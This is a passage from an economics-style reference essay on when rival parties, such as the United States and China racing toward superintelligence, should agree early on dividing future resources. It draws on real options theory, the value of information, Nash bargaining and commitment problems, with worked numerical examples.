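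Many later models reach a similar conclusion. *The Equilibrium of a Real Options Bargaining and Exercise Game* (Li and Sick, 2010) summarises them as showing that enough competition can push the threshold back to the point where value equals cost. A very high hazard rate produces the same limit, but here it comes entirely from each firm's fear of the others.

The premium for waiting does not always disappear. In *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, Novy-Marx (2007) finds that it remains significant when competing firms differ from one another, so they still pass up some profitable projects. In *Strategic Capital Budgeting*, Pawlina and Kort (2003) consider two identical firms that can each replace an old factory with one that is cheaper to run. The firms race if the replacement is cheap, but wait and replace their factories at the same time if it is expensive. In both cases,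 greater uncertainty about demand lengthens the expected wait. Fudenberg and Tirole also find that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can adopt late together, which is the best symmetric outcome for them.

Pre-emption models apply only partly to dividing future resources. A firm that fears pre-emption can protect itself by investing, but a party to a division cannot make an agreement alone. The step it can take alone is to try to seize control before its rival does, which ends the chance to agree. Fear of being second therefore gives each party a reason to sign an agreement, but also a reason to race for control.

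A race can make the fallback worse as well as more likely. If the parties in the running example neglect safety as they race, and this adds a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves nothing of value, L falls from 50 to 40 and h* falls from 59 to 49 percent. Anything that makes moving first less rewarding lets both sides take time to reflect at less risk, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's case of late adoption.

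Natural gas producers in Alberta often cooperated instead of racing. Li and Sick collected data on 513 gas fields discovered since 1904 and found an average lag of about 31 years between discovery and production. In about 61 percent of the developed fields, the processing plant served several fields with different operators. Cooperation was less likely when gas prices were high at the start of production, which Li and Sick attribute to the second firm being more able to afford its own plant. The long lags are consistent with the theory that firms hold on to their options, though a field may also lie idle because it is unprofitable.

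### Evidence from oil and gas drilling

Oil drilling in Texas provides better evidence that people weigh such options sensibly. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (2014), Kellogg compared drilling activity with the expected volatility of oil prices. Firms should in theory hold back when prices become harder to predict, because drilling is irreversible. They did, and the size of their response was consistent with the theory. Volatility estimated from the prices of oil futures options explained their behaviour better than volatility estimated from past prices, which suggests that they were looking ahead. Kellogg also estimates that ignoring changes in volatility would have cost them a significant amount.

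Possible expiry also affects when firms drill for oil and gas. An American oil or gas lease usually gives a firm between three and ten years to drill a productive well. If the firm succeeds, it keeps the lease for as long as the well produces. Otherwise, the lease ends. Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024), in *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, studied the Haynesville Shale, a gas formation in Louisiana where wells cost about $10 million each. Firms drilled a disproportionate number of wells in the last months before leases expired. Many leases had only one well, drilled just before the deadline.

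Herrnstadt and colleagues estimate that some of these wells had negative expected profits. This is consistent with the rule that expiry never justifies a commitment worth less than its cost, because the value of a first well includes the options on all the later ones. A single well in the Haynesville keeps all the current leases within a square mile from expiring and gives the firm an indefinite right to drill more wells there. Similarly, an early agreement on dividing future resources could be worth signing even if its terms were slightly worse than the fallback, provided it kept a better agreement possible later. A division that settled everything permanently would not have this extra value.

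Herrnstadt and colleagues simulated leases with and without deadlines, and found that a deadline alone makes firms drill sooner than would be best for the firm and the landowner together. But leases also include a *royalty*, a share of revenue that the firm pays the owner. A royalty delays drilling because it reduces the firm's income but not its costs. With a 25 percent royalty, adding a deadline recovers 7.3 percent of the value lost to the royalty. It recovers 42.6 percent in a simplified case with room for only one well, where output does not depend on how much water the firm pumps in.

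A self-imposed deadline for dividing the future would have the same drawback. It would cut reflection short for no benefit unless the parties had some other motive to delay for too long. For example, a politician might delay to avoid defending an unpopular compromise today, and might be out of office by the time the window closes.

Drilling decisions are a favourable test of human judgement because oil companies make them many times, see the results within a few years, and can look up the price of oil every day. People making a single, permanent choice about the future have none of these advantages.

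### Where the financial analogy fails

In McDonald and Siegel's model of a firm, V is a market price, which the firm could find by building its project and selling it. A government cannot sell the benefits of a canal, so for public projects McDonald and Siegel let V be the analysts' best guess of the gain in welfare. For a division of future resources, V is even further from a market price, because the analysts also disagree about what counts as a gain.

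For risk-averse investors, McDonald and Siegel also derive the discount rate from markets, using the returns on assets with the same risk as the project. This method can't provide a rate for uncertainty about whether utilitarianism is true, because no asset's price depends on the answer.

One argument for acting sooner under uncertainty does not apply to dividing future resources, because it depends on a market that prices risk, and there is no market for moral risk. Gryglewicz, Huisman and Kort (2008), in *Finite project life and uncertainty effects on investment*, find that greater uncertainty can hasten investment if the project is short-lived and uncertainty is low to begin with. This happens because investors demand a higher return on riskier projects, which makes the option more expensive to hold. If the discount rate does not respond to risk, uncertainty raises the threshold for investing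 however long the project lasts.

A more serious difficulty is that credences do not move like share prices. A share price has no upper limit, and in McDonald and Siegel's model it fluctuates as much in its hundredth year as in its first. A credence must stay between zero and one, and people have less left to learn as they approach certainty, so a credence that keeps responding to good evidence must eventually settle down. The value of waiting for moral information therefore runs out, unlike the value of waiting for a better price. McDonald and Siegel cite work showing that greater variance can make an option less valuable if V is close to a floor from which it cannot recover.

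The parties to a division also differ from a firm in the news they hope for. A firm wants V to rise and holds back after bad news, whereas the parties welcome strong evidence for either view because it lets them improve on an even split.

McDonald and Siegel's threshold therefore corresponds here to a level of confidence at which the parties should stop waiting and sign. Suppose that evidence arrives as a steady but noisy signal, strong enough that after ten years the better-supported view is correct 80 percent of the time. The parties can at any moment sign the division that best fits their current credences. At a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, they should wait until they are about 83 percent confident in one view. At 10 percent a year, they should sign once they are 66 percent confident. Above about 12 percent a year, they should sign an even split immediately.

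These numbers depend on how fast evidence will arrive. The Texas drillers could infer the expected volatility of oil prices from option prices. There is no options market for ethical conclusions, so the parties would have to use the uneven record of how people have changed their minds before to estimate how much they are likely to learn.

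## Why not knowing who will win favours early agreement

While the parties wait to learn more about ethics, they also learn who is winning the race for power. Better ethical knowledge can improve a division of future resources, but knowing the winner can make agreement impossible, because the winner may no longer have a reason to share. Insurance depends on the same uncertainty. Before a fire, homeowners will pay a small premium to avoid a small chance of ruin, and the insurer profits from the many houses that survive. Once everyone knows which house has burned, no insurer will cover it and the other owners have no reason to pay.

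### How information can destroy value

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community whose members own claims to corn, each paying out in only one kind of weather. They can trade claims to spread their risks. If a forecaster announces the weather before they trade, some claims become worthless and their owners have nothing left to exchange. Nobody knows beforehand whether the announcement will make them richer or poorer, so people who dislike risk would pay the forecaster to keep quiet until they have finished trading.

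In Forethought's example, two parties will hold 100 and 25 units, or the reverse, and plan to split the total equally. If a forecaster reveals the outcome before they sign, the party due 100 units will refuse to share. The value that each could expect beforehand then falls from 7.91 back to 7.5, which is the value of a guaranteed 56.25 units. The equal split gives each party 62.5 units, so each would give up as much as 6.25 units to keep the forecaster from revealing the outcome before they sign.

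This does not contradict Good's theorem, which concerns one person choosing alone. The forecaster's announcement changes what the other party will agree to.

Hirshleifer's result holds fully only in pure exchange, where people can trade what they have but cannot produce more. If farmers can respond to a forecast by planting a different crop, the larger harvest may outweigh the lost chance to share risks. Hirshleifer also distinguishes *foreknowledge* of something everyone will eventually see, such as the weather, from *discovery* of something that would stay hidden unless people looked for it, such as a physical law. Knowing who will win a race for power is foreknowledge and mainly affects who gets the galaxies. Moral knowledge, if there is any to be had, is a discovery and could improve what people do with every galaxy they own.

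Information that is useless to the community can still be valuable to one person. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can consume 333 units of corn instead of 200, at the expense of everyone who trades without knowing. People therefore spend resources on finding out early. Rival powers have a similar motive to find out which of them is ahead. If one succeeds, agreement becomes harder even though the other still doesn't know, because an offer to share equally may look like a sign that whoever makes it expects to lose.

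### Ignorance about position and ignorance about value

Philosophers have long used ignorance to explain how people with conflicting interests could agree. In 1955, John Harsanyi imagined people choosing a society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position they would occupy. He showed that if they maximise expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of individual utilities. John Rawls argued in 1971 that they would instead use the *maximin* rule and choose the arrangement with the best worst case.

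If returns diminish, two powers with equal chances of winning would share under either Harsanyi's rule or Rawls's. If returns are linear, sharing and a race produce the same total, so Harsanyi's parties would be indifferent. Rawls's parties would still share, because a race leaves the loser with almost nothing.

Harsanyi and Rawls asked people to imagine being ignorant, whereas the economist James Buchanan relied on ignorance that people really have. Econlib explains that his standard example is the law on liability for accidents. People know a great deal about themselves, but hardly anyone knows whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly everyone could agree on the same rules. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* says that such uncertainty greatly widens the scope for agreement, but leaves open whether everyone would agree.

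The United States and China are in Buchanan's situation only while neither knows who will win. Once the result is known, the winner could still imagine not knowing it, as Rawls recommends, but would have no selfish reason to act as if it were still unknown.

One reader of Forethought's summary of its paper on early agreements doubts that such deals must happen "early or never". Some agents might later act as if they had insured one another in advance, because they recognise that they would all have wanted to. The winner would then share without a treaty, though the reader concedes that agents may not be this sophisticated by the first time it matters. This possibility improves the fallback. In this reference's running example, an even chance that the winner will share equally raises L from 50 to 60.4 and the break-even closing probability from 59 to 74 percent.

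None of these thinkers is concerned with ignorance about what is valuable. Rawls's veil also hides people's own ideas of a good life, but not knowing which view they hold is different from not knowing which view is right. Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, separate people's interests from their theories, and associate social contracts mainly with interests and dialogue mainly with theories. This distinction matters for timing because a contract can insure people against a bad position only if they sign before they know their positions, while dialogue can correct mistaken values but takes time.

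### A race between two powers

Fin Moorhouse's 2026 Forethought paper on early agreements includes a model of a deal between the United States and China. Without a deal, one country gains a decisive strategic advantage and controls 10,000 units of resources, while the other controls 1. If they agree in advance and both keep their word, they can divide 10,000 units in any proportion.

Both sides have logarithmic utility, so they value each tenfold increase in resources equally. In base-10 logarithms, victory is worth 4 and defeat is worth 0. If the United States wins with probability p, the race has an expected utility of 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China.

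The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a party values as much as the gamble. For the United States, this is the amount whose logarithm is 4p, or 10^(4p) units. For China it is 10^(4(1−p)). Neither side will accept less than its certainty equivalent, so whatever is left over is the surplus that a deal creates:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's certainty equivalent | Other side's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
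|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, each side would rather have 101 units for certain than a coin flip for 10,000, so almost any division is better for both than a race. The leader will accept an equal split until its chance of winning passes about 92 percent. With a 99 percent chance, it demands at least 91 percent of the resources.

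These figures depend heavily on what the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the surplus would be 8,000 at even odds and about 3,500 when the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning. If the loser kept nothing, logarithmic utility would make defeat infinitely bad, and each side would accept any share of the resources, however small, to avoid the slightest risk of it, which is more cautious than any real government.

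The model also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 95 percent chance of winning, each demands 6,310 units, and together they demand more than is available. They can still agree if they are somewhat overconfident, because both accept an equal split as long as neither puts its own chance above 92 percent. In the running example, where returns diminish more slowly, the limit is 71 percent. Under linear utility, they cannot agree if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent.

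### What happens as the odds become known

If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will give one side a 90 percent chance of winning, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side the news favours.

Moorhouse proves that news reduces the expected surplus from any starting point. If both sides reason well from the same evidence, neither can expect the odds to move in its favour, because it would already have taken any such trend into account. The expected value of tomorrow's p is therefore today's p, which makes p a *martingale*. The graph of the surplus against p peaks at 50 percent and bends downwards on both sides, so a move towards even odds adds less to the surplus than an equal move away from them subtracts. By Jensen's inequality, the average surplus after the news is smaller than the surplus today.

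Moorhouse finds that if the two sides always split the surplus equally, the side that is behind loses by waiting, even though its luck might change, and the leader gains. For example, suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning today, and news will soon move this to either 95 or 65 percent, with equal probability. If they sign today, the leader receives its certainty equivalent of 1,585 units plus half of the surplus, for a total of 5,789. If they wait, the leader will get 8,154 after good news and 5,187 after bad news, an average of 6,670. The other side's average falls by the same amount, from 4,211 to 3,330.

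The side that is behind can still bring the agreement forward by offering a larger share. The leader dislikes risk, so an even chance of 8,154 or 5,187 units is worth only about 6,503 to it. The other side values waiting at about 2,981 units. Both therefore gain from signing today if the leader gets between 6,503 and 7,019 units.

Moorhouse says this payment comes from the surplus that waiting would destroy. In the example, the expected surplus falls by almost 1,800 units, but the two sides would gain only about 516 by signing early. This is because they would still have 10,000 units to divide after the news. Signing early removes only the uncertainty about the terms, unless the delay might also prevent them from agreeing at all.

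### Counting gains in utility

With linear utility, there is no surplus. An 80 percent chance of 10,000 units is worth about 8,000 units and a 20 percent chance about 2,000, so the two certainty equivalents add up to the full 10,000. The same is true at any other odds, so news about who is ahead does not affect the surplus, and neither side would give up resources to suppress it.

Even with logarithmic utility, some of the model's results depend on counting in units of resources. Moorhouse points out that racing becomes more attractive over time when measured by its certainty equivalent. If news moves the odds from even to 90–10, a side's certainty equivalent changes from 100 units to 3,981 if it is the favourite or 2.5 if it is not, an average of about 1,992. But its expected utility changes from 2 to either 3.6 or 0.4, which still averages 2. Before the news, the side would value an even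 chance of 3,981 or 2.5 units at 100, so the prospect of news does not make it better off.

The surplus also falls less when measured in utility. An equal split gives the two sides a combined utility of 7.4, compared with 4 for a race, so the gain is 3.4 at any odds. The leader will reject an equal split once its chance of winning passes 92 percent, but even at 99 percent it would accept 9,120 units and leave the other side with 880. That division has a combined utility of 6.9, so the gain has fallen by about 15 percent, while the surplus in units has fallen by 91 percent. Adding the utilities assumes that they are comparable between the two countries, as Harsanyi's argument also seems to require. The leader would gain almost nothing from a late deal, but the deal could save the other side from near-total defeat.

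The leader's advantage from delay also depends on how the two sides bargain. If they chose terms that raised both sides' utility by the same amount, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would receive about 9,960 units today. Waiting for news that moved its chance to 95 or 65 percent would be worth only about 9,697 units to it. The other side would also lose slightly by waiting, exchanging 40 units for a gamble worth 39, so both sides would want to sign at once.

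Moorhouse's main conclusion still holds. The two sides do not know today what terms they will get later, whatever rule they expect to use then. If both are risk-averse, both would rather have the average of those terms for certain. This argument does not require comparing utilities or depend on the exact shape of the utility function, but it assumes that the sides have nothing else to gain by waiting, such as moral knowledge.

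The square root in the running example is less extreme than a logarithm. If each side cares only about its own view, a chance p of winning everything is worth 100p, the same as a guaranteed share of p². As a fraction of all resources, the surplus is therefore 1 − p² − (1 − p)², or 2p(1 − p). It is 50 percent at even odds, 18 percent when the leader's chance is 90 percent, and about 2 percent when it is 99 percent.

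Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same kind of comparison in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think the United States and China could agree to share because each would value a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of all of it. In the running example, the guarantee is worth 44.7 and the gamble 20. They also argue that a leader should prefer a guaranteed 80 percent to an 80 percent chance of everything, since AI could create so much wealth that the last fifth would matter little. In the example, those options are worth 89.4 and 80, so the stronger side gains much less from the guarantee than the weaker side does.

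### Betting on the size of the total and on moral questions

Moorhouse describes two other kinds of deal that people can make only before they know the outcome. In one, the parties are unsure how large the total will be. Suppose two people will each receive either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. One has linear utility and values this prospect at 55. The other is more cautious, with logarithmic utility, and values it at 31.6. They agree that the cautious person will hand over 30 units if the total is large and receive 8 if it is small. The prospect is now worth 66 to the person with linear utility and 35.5 to the cautious one. Linear utility made a deal between the two powers pointless, but it helps here because the gain comes from the parties' different attitudes to risk.

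People with linear moral values can also benefit from an early agreement. By insuring others, they get more resources on average but accept the risk of ending up with very little.

The other kind of deal concerns moral questions. Ava and Ben each have 50 units. Reflection has a 10 percent chance of vindicating a moral theory under which each unit does 100 times as much good. Ava cares only about doing good, while Ben values his resources equally in either case. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is vindicated, and Ava promises Ben 6 of hers if it is not. Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4.

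They could agree in advance to settle the bet by asking a future AI model that both trust. Nobody would accept such a bet once the answer was known, so moral information can also destroy opportunities to trade.

However strongly Ava feels, her gains are limited. With only Ben to trade with, she can at most double her holdings in the case she cares about. In a large market of people who do not share her concern, she could sell everything she would own if the theory is wrong and buy claims that pay out if it is right. If the theory has probability q and multiplies the good that each unit does by m, this raises her expected impact by a factor of

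m/(qm + 1 − q).

For Ava, the factor is about 9.2. It cannot exceed 1/q, which is 10, however large m is. The limit is tighter for great powers, because neither can buy more than the other owns.

### Which news arrives first

Parties who postpone a division may learn what is right before or after they learn who is stronger. If they learn what is right while power is still balanced, neither side can impose its own view, so both have a reason to listen. If one side first learns that it will win, it can ignore any moral answer they find later.

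The running example shows how much this order matters. Suppose each side backs its own view until reflection settles the question, and both then follow the answer if power is still balanced. The odds are even today, but news might give one side a 90 percent chance of winning before any moral answer arrives. The window is still open, but the leader now values the race at 90 and will accept no less than 81 percent of resources. An onlooker who thinks each view is equally likely to be correct values an 81–19 division at 66.8 and an even split at 70.7.

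The parties could therefore plan to reflect until they get either a moral answer or news about the race. If the news comes first, they would sign the most balanced division that the leader will accept. The last column of the table shows how many times faster than moral answers the news must arrive before signing an even split today is better than this plan.

| Leader's chance after the news | Most balanced split it accepts | Value of that split | Break-even ratio |
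|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81–19 | 66.8 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 90–10 | 63.1 | 3.9 |
| 99% | 98–2 | 56.6 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 100–0 | 50 | 1.4 |

The bottom row is the earlier case in which the window closes without warning. If the news leaves some doubt about the winner, waiting is reasonable in many more circumstances, because a late and lopsided agreement is still much better than none. If the leader's chance of winning stays below about 71 percent, the news does not hurt the onlooker, since the leader would still accept an even split. The parties therefore have much more time for reflection in a race that changes gradually and publicly than in one that a secret breakthrough could decide overnight.

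For a party that will never change its mind, moral reflection is a gamble on which side will win. If reflection is equally likely to vindicate either view, and the vindicated side then gets everything, each such party can expect only 50 from waiting. Both should prefer an even split today, even if the chance to agree will never expire, just as Hirshleifer's traders would pay the forecaster to stay silent.

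They might wait anyway if each is sure of being right. Hirshleifer compares this with a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. No owner would pay for the race alone, but several owners will share the cost if each expects to make $90 by betting on their own horse. In a reply to Forethought's summary, a reader, OscarD, proposes using such confidence to help the United States and China agree. They could jointly build a superintelligent AI and let it reflect on ethics, since each side presumably believes that honest reflection would support its own system. This would make an agreement look better to both sides, though they could not both be right.

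## Losing leverage, and whether an early agreement would be kept

A party that waits may still be able to agree to a division later, but on much worse terms. An early agreement, however, might not be kept as one party becomes far stronger than the others, a risk the calculation has so far left out.

### What a party could get without an agreement

*Leverage* is a party's ability to get good terms, and it depends on what that party could get without an agreement. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) explains this with the sale of a house. Aruna would sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. If house prices rise before they agree, the deal will fall through, but Aruna will gain £3,000 by selling to someone else and Mohan will gain £7,000 by buying elsewhere. She therefore refuses any price below £53,000, and he refuses any price above £63,000.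 If they are equally patient and equally cautious, they will probably settle in the middle, at £58,000. If Aruna could gain £8,000 elsewhere, the middle would be £60,500.

A formula devised by the mathematician John Nash extends this idea to cases in which one party's loss is not exactly the other's gain. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without one. In the running example, suppose that each party cares only about its own view and that the stronger one has a chance p of winning everything. The stronger party then receives the share s that maximises

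(100√s − 100p) × (100√(1 − s) − 100(1 − p)).

| Stronger party's chance of winning | Weaker party's share | Value of that share to the weaker party | Value of the race to the weaker party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70.7 | 50 |
| 70% | 28% | 53.3 | 30 |
| 80% | 18% | 42.5 | 20 |
| 90% | 8% | 28.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.7% | 8.5 | 1 |

The weaker party always gains by signing, but its share shrinks slightly faster than its chance of winning. It also gets less if it is the more cautious party, because it is then more anxious to keep the talks from breaking down. Tomasik applies Nash's formula to a case where the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, and gets utilities of about 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists. His curve fits the case where the ecologists have linear returns and the welfarists value the square root of their share. On that reading, the welfarists get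 about 11 percent of resources, compared with 18 percent when both sides are equally cautious.

Leverage also depends on how the talks could fail. If another buyer offers Aruna £59,000 when Mohan is offering £60,000, she gains nothing by threatening to leave, because Mohan knows she would not do it. Muthoo calls this the outside option principle. Suppose the race for power would begin only if someone walked out of the talks. A leader with a 60 percent chance of winning would value the race at 60 and an even split at 70.7, so it would not walk out over an even split, and the weaker party could insist on half. But if the race continues during the talks and could end them at any moment, Nash's formula applies and the leader gets 61 percent. The weaker party would therefore get better terms if both sides paused the race while they negotiated.

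### Who should settle and who should hold out

A party that expects to lose leverage should settle early, and a party that expects to gain it has a reason to hold out. Unpredictable news alone is not enough reason to wait. In the surplus model, the leader gains by waiting if the two sides always split the surplus equally in units of resources, but both sides lose by waiting under Nash's formula. For example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning gets a share it values at 90.5 if it settles today. If it waits for news that will move its chance to either 90 or 70 percent, its expected value falls to 90.2 and the other side's falls from 42.5 to 41.1.

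A predictable trend is different because both sides can expect the outcome of a fight to depend on when it happens, even though the agreed odds of eventually winning already reflect the trend. A country that is building data centres faster than its rival might have an even chance of winning a conflict today and an 80 percent chance in five years. It would rather negotiate in five years, while its rival would rather settle now, or even fight now.

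Tomasik gives a similar reason for holding out. The movement to reduce wild animal suffering is small, but he thinks it could grow a great deal, so he would not compromise early for too little. This reason holds only if the other side overlooks that potential growth, since otherwise it should already be willing to offer better terms.

A party may also hold out because it knows something that it cannot safely reveal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes how Russia refused to make real concessions to Japan before their 1904 war because it believed Japan was weaker. Japan knew more than Russia did about the quality of the Japanese army and about Russian weaknesses in the region. Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and Japan might have lost its advantage by explaining how it planned to win. A country that had secretly pulled ahead in AI would face the same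 problem, since proving its lead might show its rival how to catch up.

### Why the winner might break the agreement

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer. Fearon asks why rational leaders still fail to reach one. One explanation is private information, and another is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would accept a settlement if someone could enforce it, but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

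In his model, a rising state has a chance p₁ of winning a war now and a higher chance p₂ from the next period onwards. It can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will demand as much as its rival would concede rather than fight. The declining state foresees this. Even if the rising state gives up everything in the first period, the declining state does better by attacking at once if

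δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight it gives the next period relative to the present one. For a very patient state, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, because a one-time cost matters little compared with a permanent loss.

In this model, the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though it does not expect an attack. Neither state has misjudged the other or is especially greedy. Fearon sees some of this reasoning in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to press its interests in the Balkans too hard, but a stronger Russia would have had no reason to keep the promise. Fearon doubts this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

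Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. Let B be the total value that two parties have to divide, now and in future. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be the amounts that each could secure at time t by using its power, for example by going to war. If party 1 is the rising one, bargaining must fail when

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

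Bargaining fails when the rising party's power grows by more than the bargaining surplus in a single period. The surplus is what would be left after each party received what it could secure by force.

Suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and that two sides are equally likely to win today but one side's chance of victory will soon rise to 80 percent. If returns are linear, the declining side can expect 40 percent of resources by fighting now (half of the remaining four fifths). Later, the rising side could expect 64 percent by fighting, so it will never leave its rival more than 36 percent. The declining side therefore does better by fighting now. For very patient parties, bargaining fails in general if the rising side's chance of victory increases by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of resources that war destroys. In this example the limit is 25 percentage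 points, and the increase is 30.

A slower shift of power gives the rising side time to compensate its rival. This works for a stream of tax revenue or oil, but much less well for galaxies. If both sides care equally about all future periods, almost everything they value comes after the shift, so nothing the declining side could receive during the shift would make up for its later loss. The declining side would still have to choose between 40 and 36 percent if the same shift were spread over ten small steps.

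A decisive strategic advantage is an extreme shift in power. A party that was certain to win would gain by breaking an even split unless doing so destroyed more than half of all resources. If a party in the running example could break the agreement without penalty, it would want to do so once its chance of winning passed 71 percent. The two powers have a reason to sign early because one of them may become overwhelmingly strong, but that power could then ignore the agreement.

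The agreement itself can also shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which states bargaining over territory never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. They may fight when a concession, such as a mountain pass, would suddenly make one side much stronger. Handing over advanced chips or trained AI models might have this effect, but promising distant galaxies does not, since they add nothing to anyone's present strength.

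Parties who expect a division to fail may refuse to sign it, and may even attack first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before a state develops superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

### Adding reliability to the calculation

Let k now be the chance that the parties keep an early agreement, and k′ the chance that they keep a later one. (Earlier, k stood for the chance that a takeover would also destroy a signed division.) If someone breaks either agreement, the result is the fallback. Signing now is then worth kD + (1 − k)L, which equals L + k(D − L). Deferring is worth L + (1 − h)k′(W − L), because a later agreement requires both an open window and parties who keep their word. The parties should commit when

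1 − h ≤ (k/k′) × (D − L)/(W − L).

If the two agreements are equally reliable, k and k′ cancel out and the basic rule applies again. Parties who think any division has only a one-in-ten chance of lasting should sign at the same closing probability as parties who trust each other completely. General pessimism about treaties is therefore not a reason to wait, although it reduces what either choice can achieve.

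What matters is the ratio k/k′. The table shows its effect on h* in the running example.

| Reliability of an early agreement relative to a later one (k/k′) | h* if reflection is certain to settle the question | h* if it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 38% | 0% |
| 1 | 59% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 81% |

If reflection has a 20 percent chance of success and early agreements are half as reliable as later ones, h* rises from about 22 to about 61 percent. Over ten years, this raises the break-even hazard rate from 2.5 to about 9.4 percent a year. But if an early agreement is at least 1.3 times as likely to last as a later one, the parties should sign it even if the window will never close.

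Reliability matters most when there is little to learn. Halving reliability raises h* by about 39 percentage points if reflection has a 20 percent chance of success, but by only about 21 if success is certain, because h* is already high then. With linear returns and a fallback of 50, reliability makes no difference, since even a perfectly reliable division is no better than the race.

When early and late agreements are equally likely to last, that likelihood drops out of the comparison only if a broken agreement is no worse than no agreement. A party that disarmed because it trusted the other might fight back desperately when it discovered the betrayal. If this lowers the value of a broken agreement from 50 to 40, and both early and late agreements have an even chance of lasting, the break-even closing probability rises from 22 to about 35 percent.

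Estimating k from how well treaties hold up in ordinary times would also be a mistake, because an early division is useful only if it survives the events that would have closed the window.

### What could hold two powers to their word

No court can force the United States and China to keep an agreement, and sanctions or a damaged reputation would hardly deter a country that was about to gain control of everything. Forethought considers several other ways to enforce a division.

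The two sides could grow in step, keeping roughly the balance they agreed on, and retaliate against small breaches before they become large. This requires that each side can observe the other's capabilities, that growth is balanced enough for no single breach to be decisive, and that both sides care enough about future cooperation to forgo an immediate gain. Patience therefore helps here, though in Fearon's model it made war more likely. Arms control is a partial precedent. Satellites and on-site inspections allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to check each other's nuclear arsenals, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other.

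Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why repeated dealings may not be enough to sustain an agreement. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a duel. They cannot rely on the threat of retaliation, because the victim will be dead. A race for superintelligence could be similar if one hidden breakthrough were enough to win, and Forethought worries that the key technologies might be easy to build up in secret. The rewards for going first are also a problem, and a model of the race to AGI by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

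Each side could also bind itself by installing AI systems that would retaliate against any breach, even after retaliation had become pointless, or that would damage their own country if its government broke the agreement. The Soviet nuclear retaliation system known as Dead Hand was a crude version of the first idea. An AI system could match its response to the size of the breach. But each side would still have to verify that the other's system would do what its builders promised, which Forethought describes as the same problem of observation "one layer removed".

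The two powers could also build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military force run by AI systems bound to uphold the agreement. Governments have never built such a force with people in charge, because whoever captured a force strong enough to police great powers would rule them. Forethought thinks that AI systems designed by both sides could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The powers might also merge some of their functions, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly.

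Joint development looks stronger in theory than punishing a breach afterwards, because it limits the shift of power that causes the problem. If both sides own the most capable systems, neither gains an advantage decisive enough to make a breach worthwhile. Fearon notes that rising states in classical European diplomacy sometimes accepted compensating gains for their rivals, which made preventive war less attractive. But joint institutions can be slow to build. The European Union's members took decades to merge theirs, and an agreement to divide future resources would have little protection until its own institutions were working.

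Forethought is fairly unsure whether such an agreement is possible but "more hopeful than not", partly because the mechanisms could be combined. It concedes that political leaders may find the most promising mechanisms too strange and untested to rely on. This seems a strong reason to set k low for an agreement signed today.

### Promising resources that nobody owns yet

Individuals and private groups with rival values could also make early deals, and they can use courts to enforce them. But they may want to divide wealth that does not yet exist. The reliability of such a deal would depend on how people come to own the new resources.

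If governments auction off the stars, the deal is fairly easy to enforce. The parties can give some of their present wealth to a third party, who releases it to the winner to spend at the auction. People ridiculed economists' first serious proposal to auction radio frequencies, but the first auction in the United States raised more than $600 million, and companies now routinely trade the licences. A start-up and an established phone company could have bet on whether the auctions would take place.

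If governments instead give every citizen an equal claim to the stars, present wealth may become a tiny fraction of the total. People could then make a large enough deal only by promising part of their future income. Forethought finds that courts in most common-law countries would probably not enforce such a promise. A person generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist, and the law restricts the sale of guaranteed future income to protect people from bad bargains. Private enforcement is possible, but a third party cannot hold wealth that nobody has received yet.

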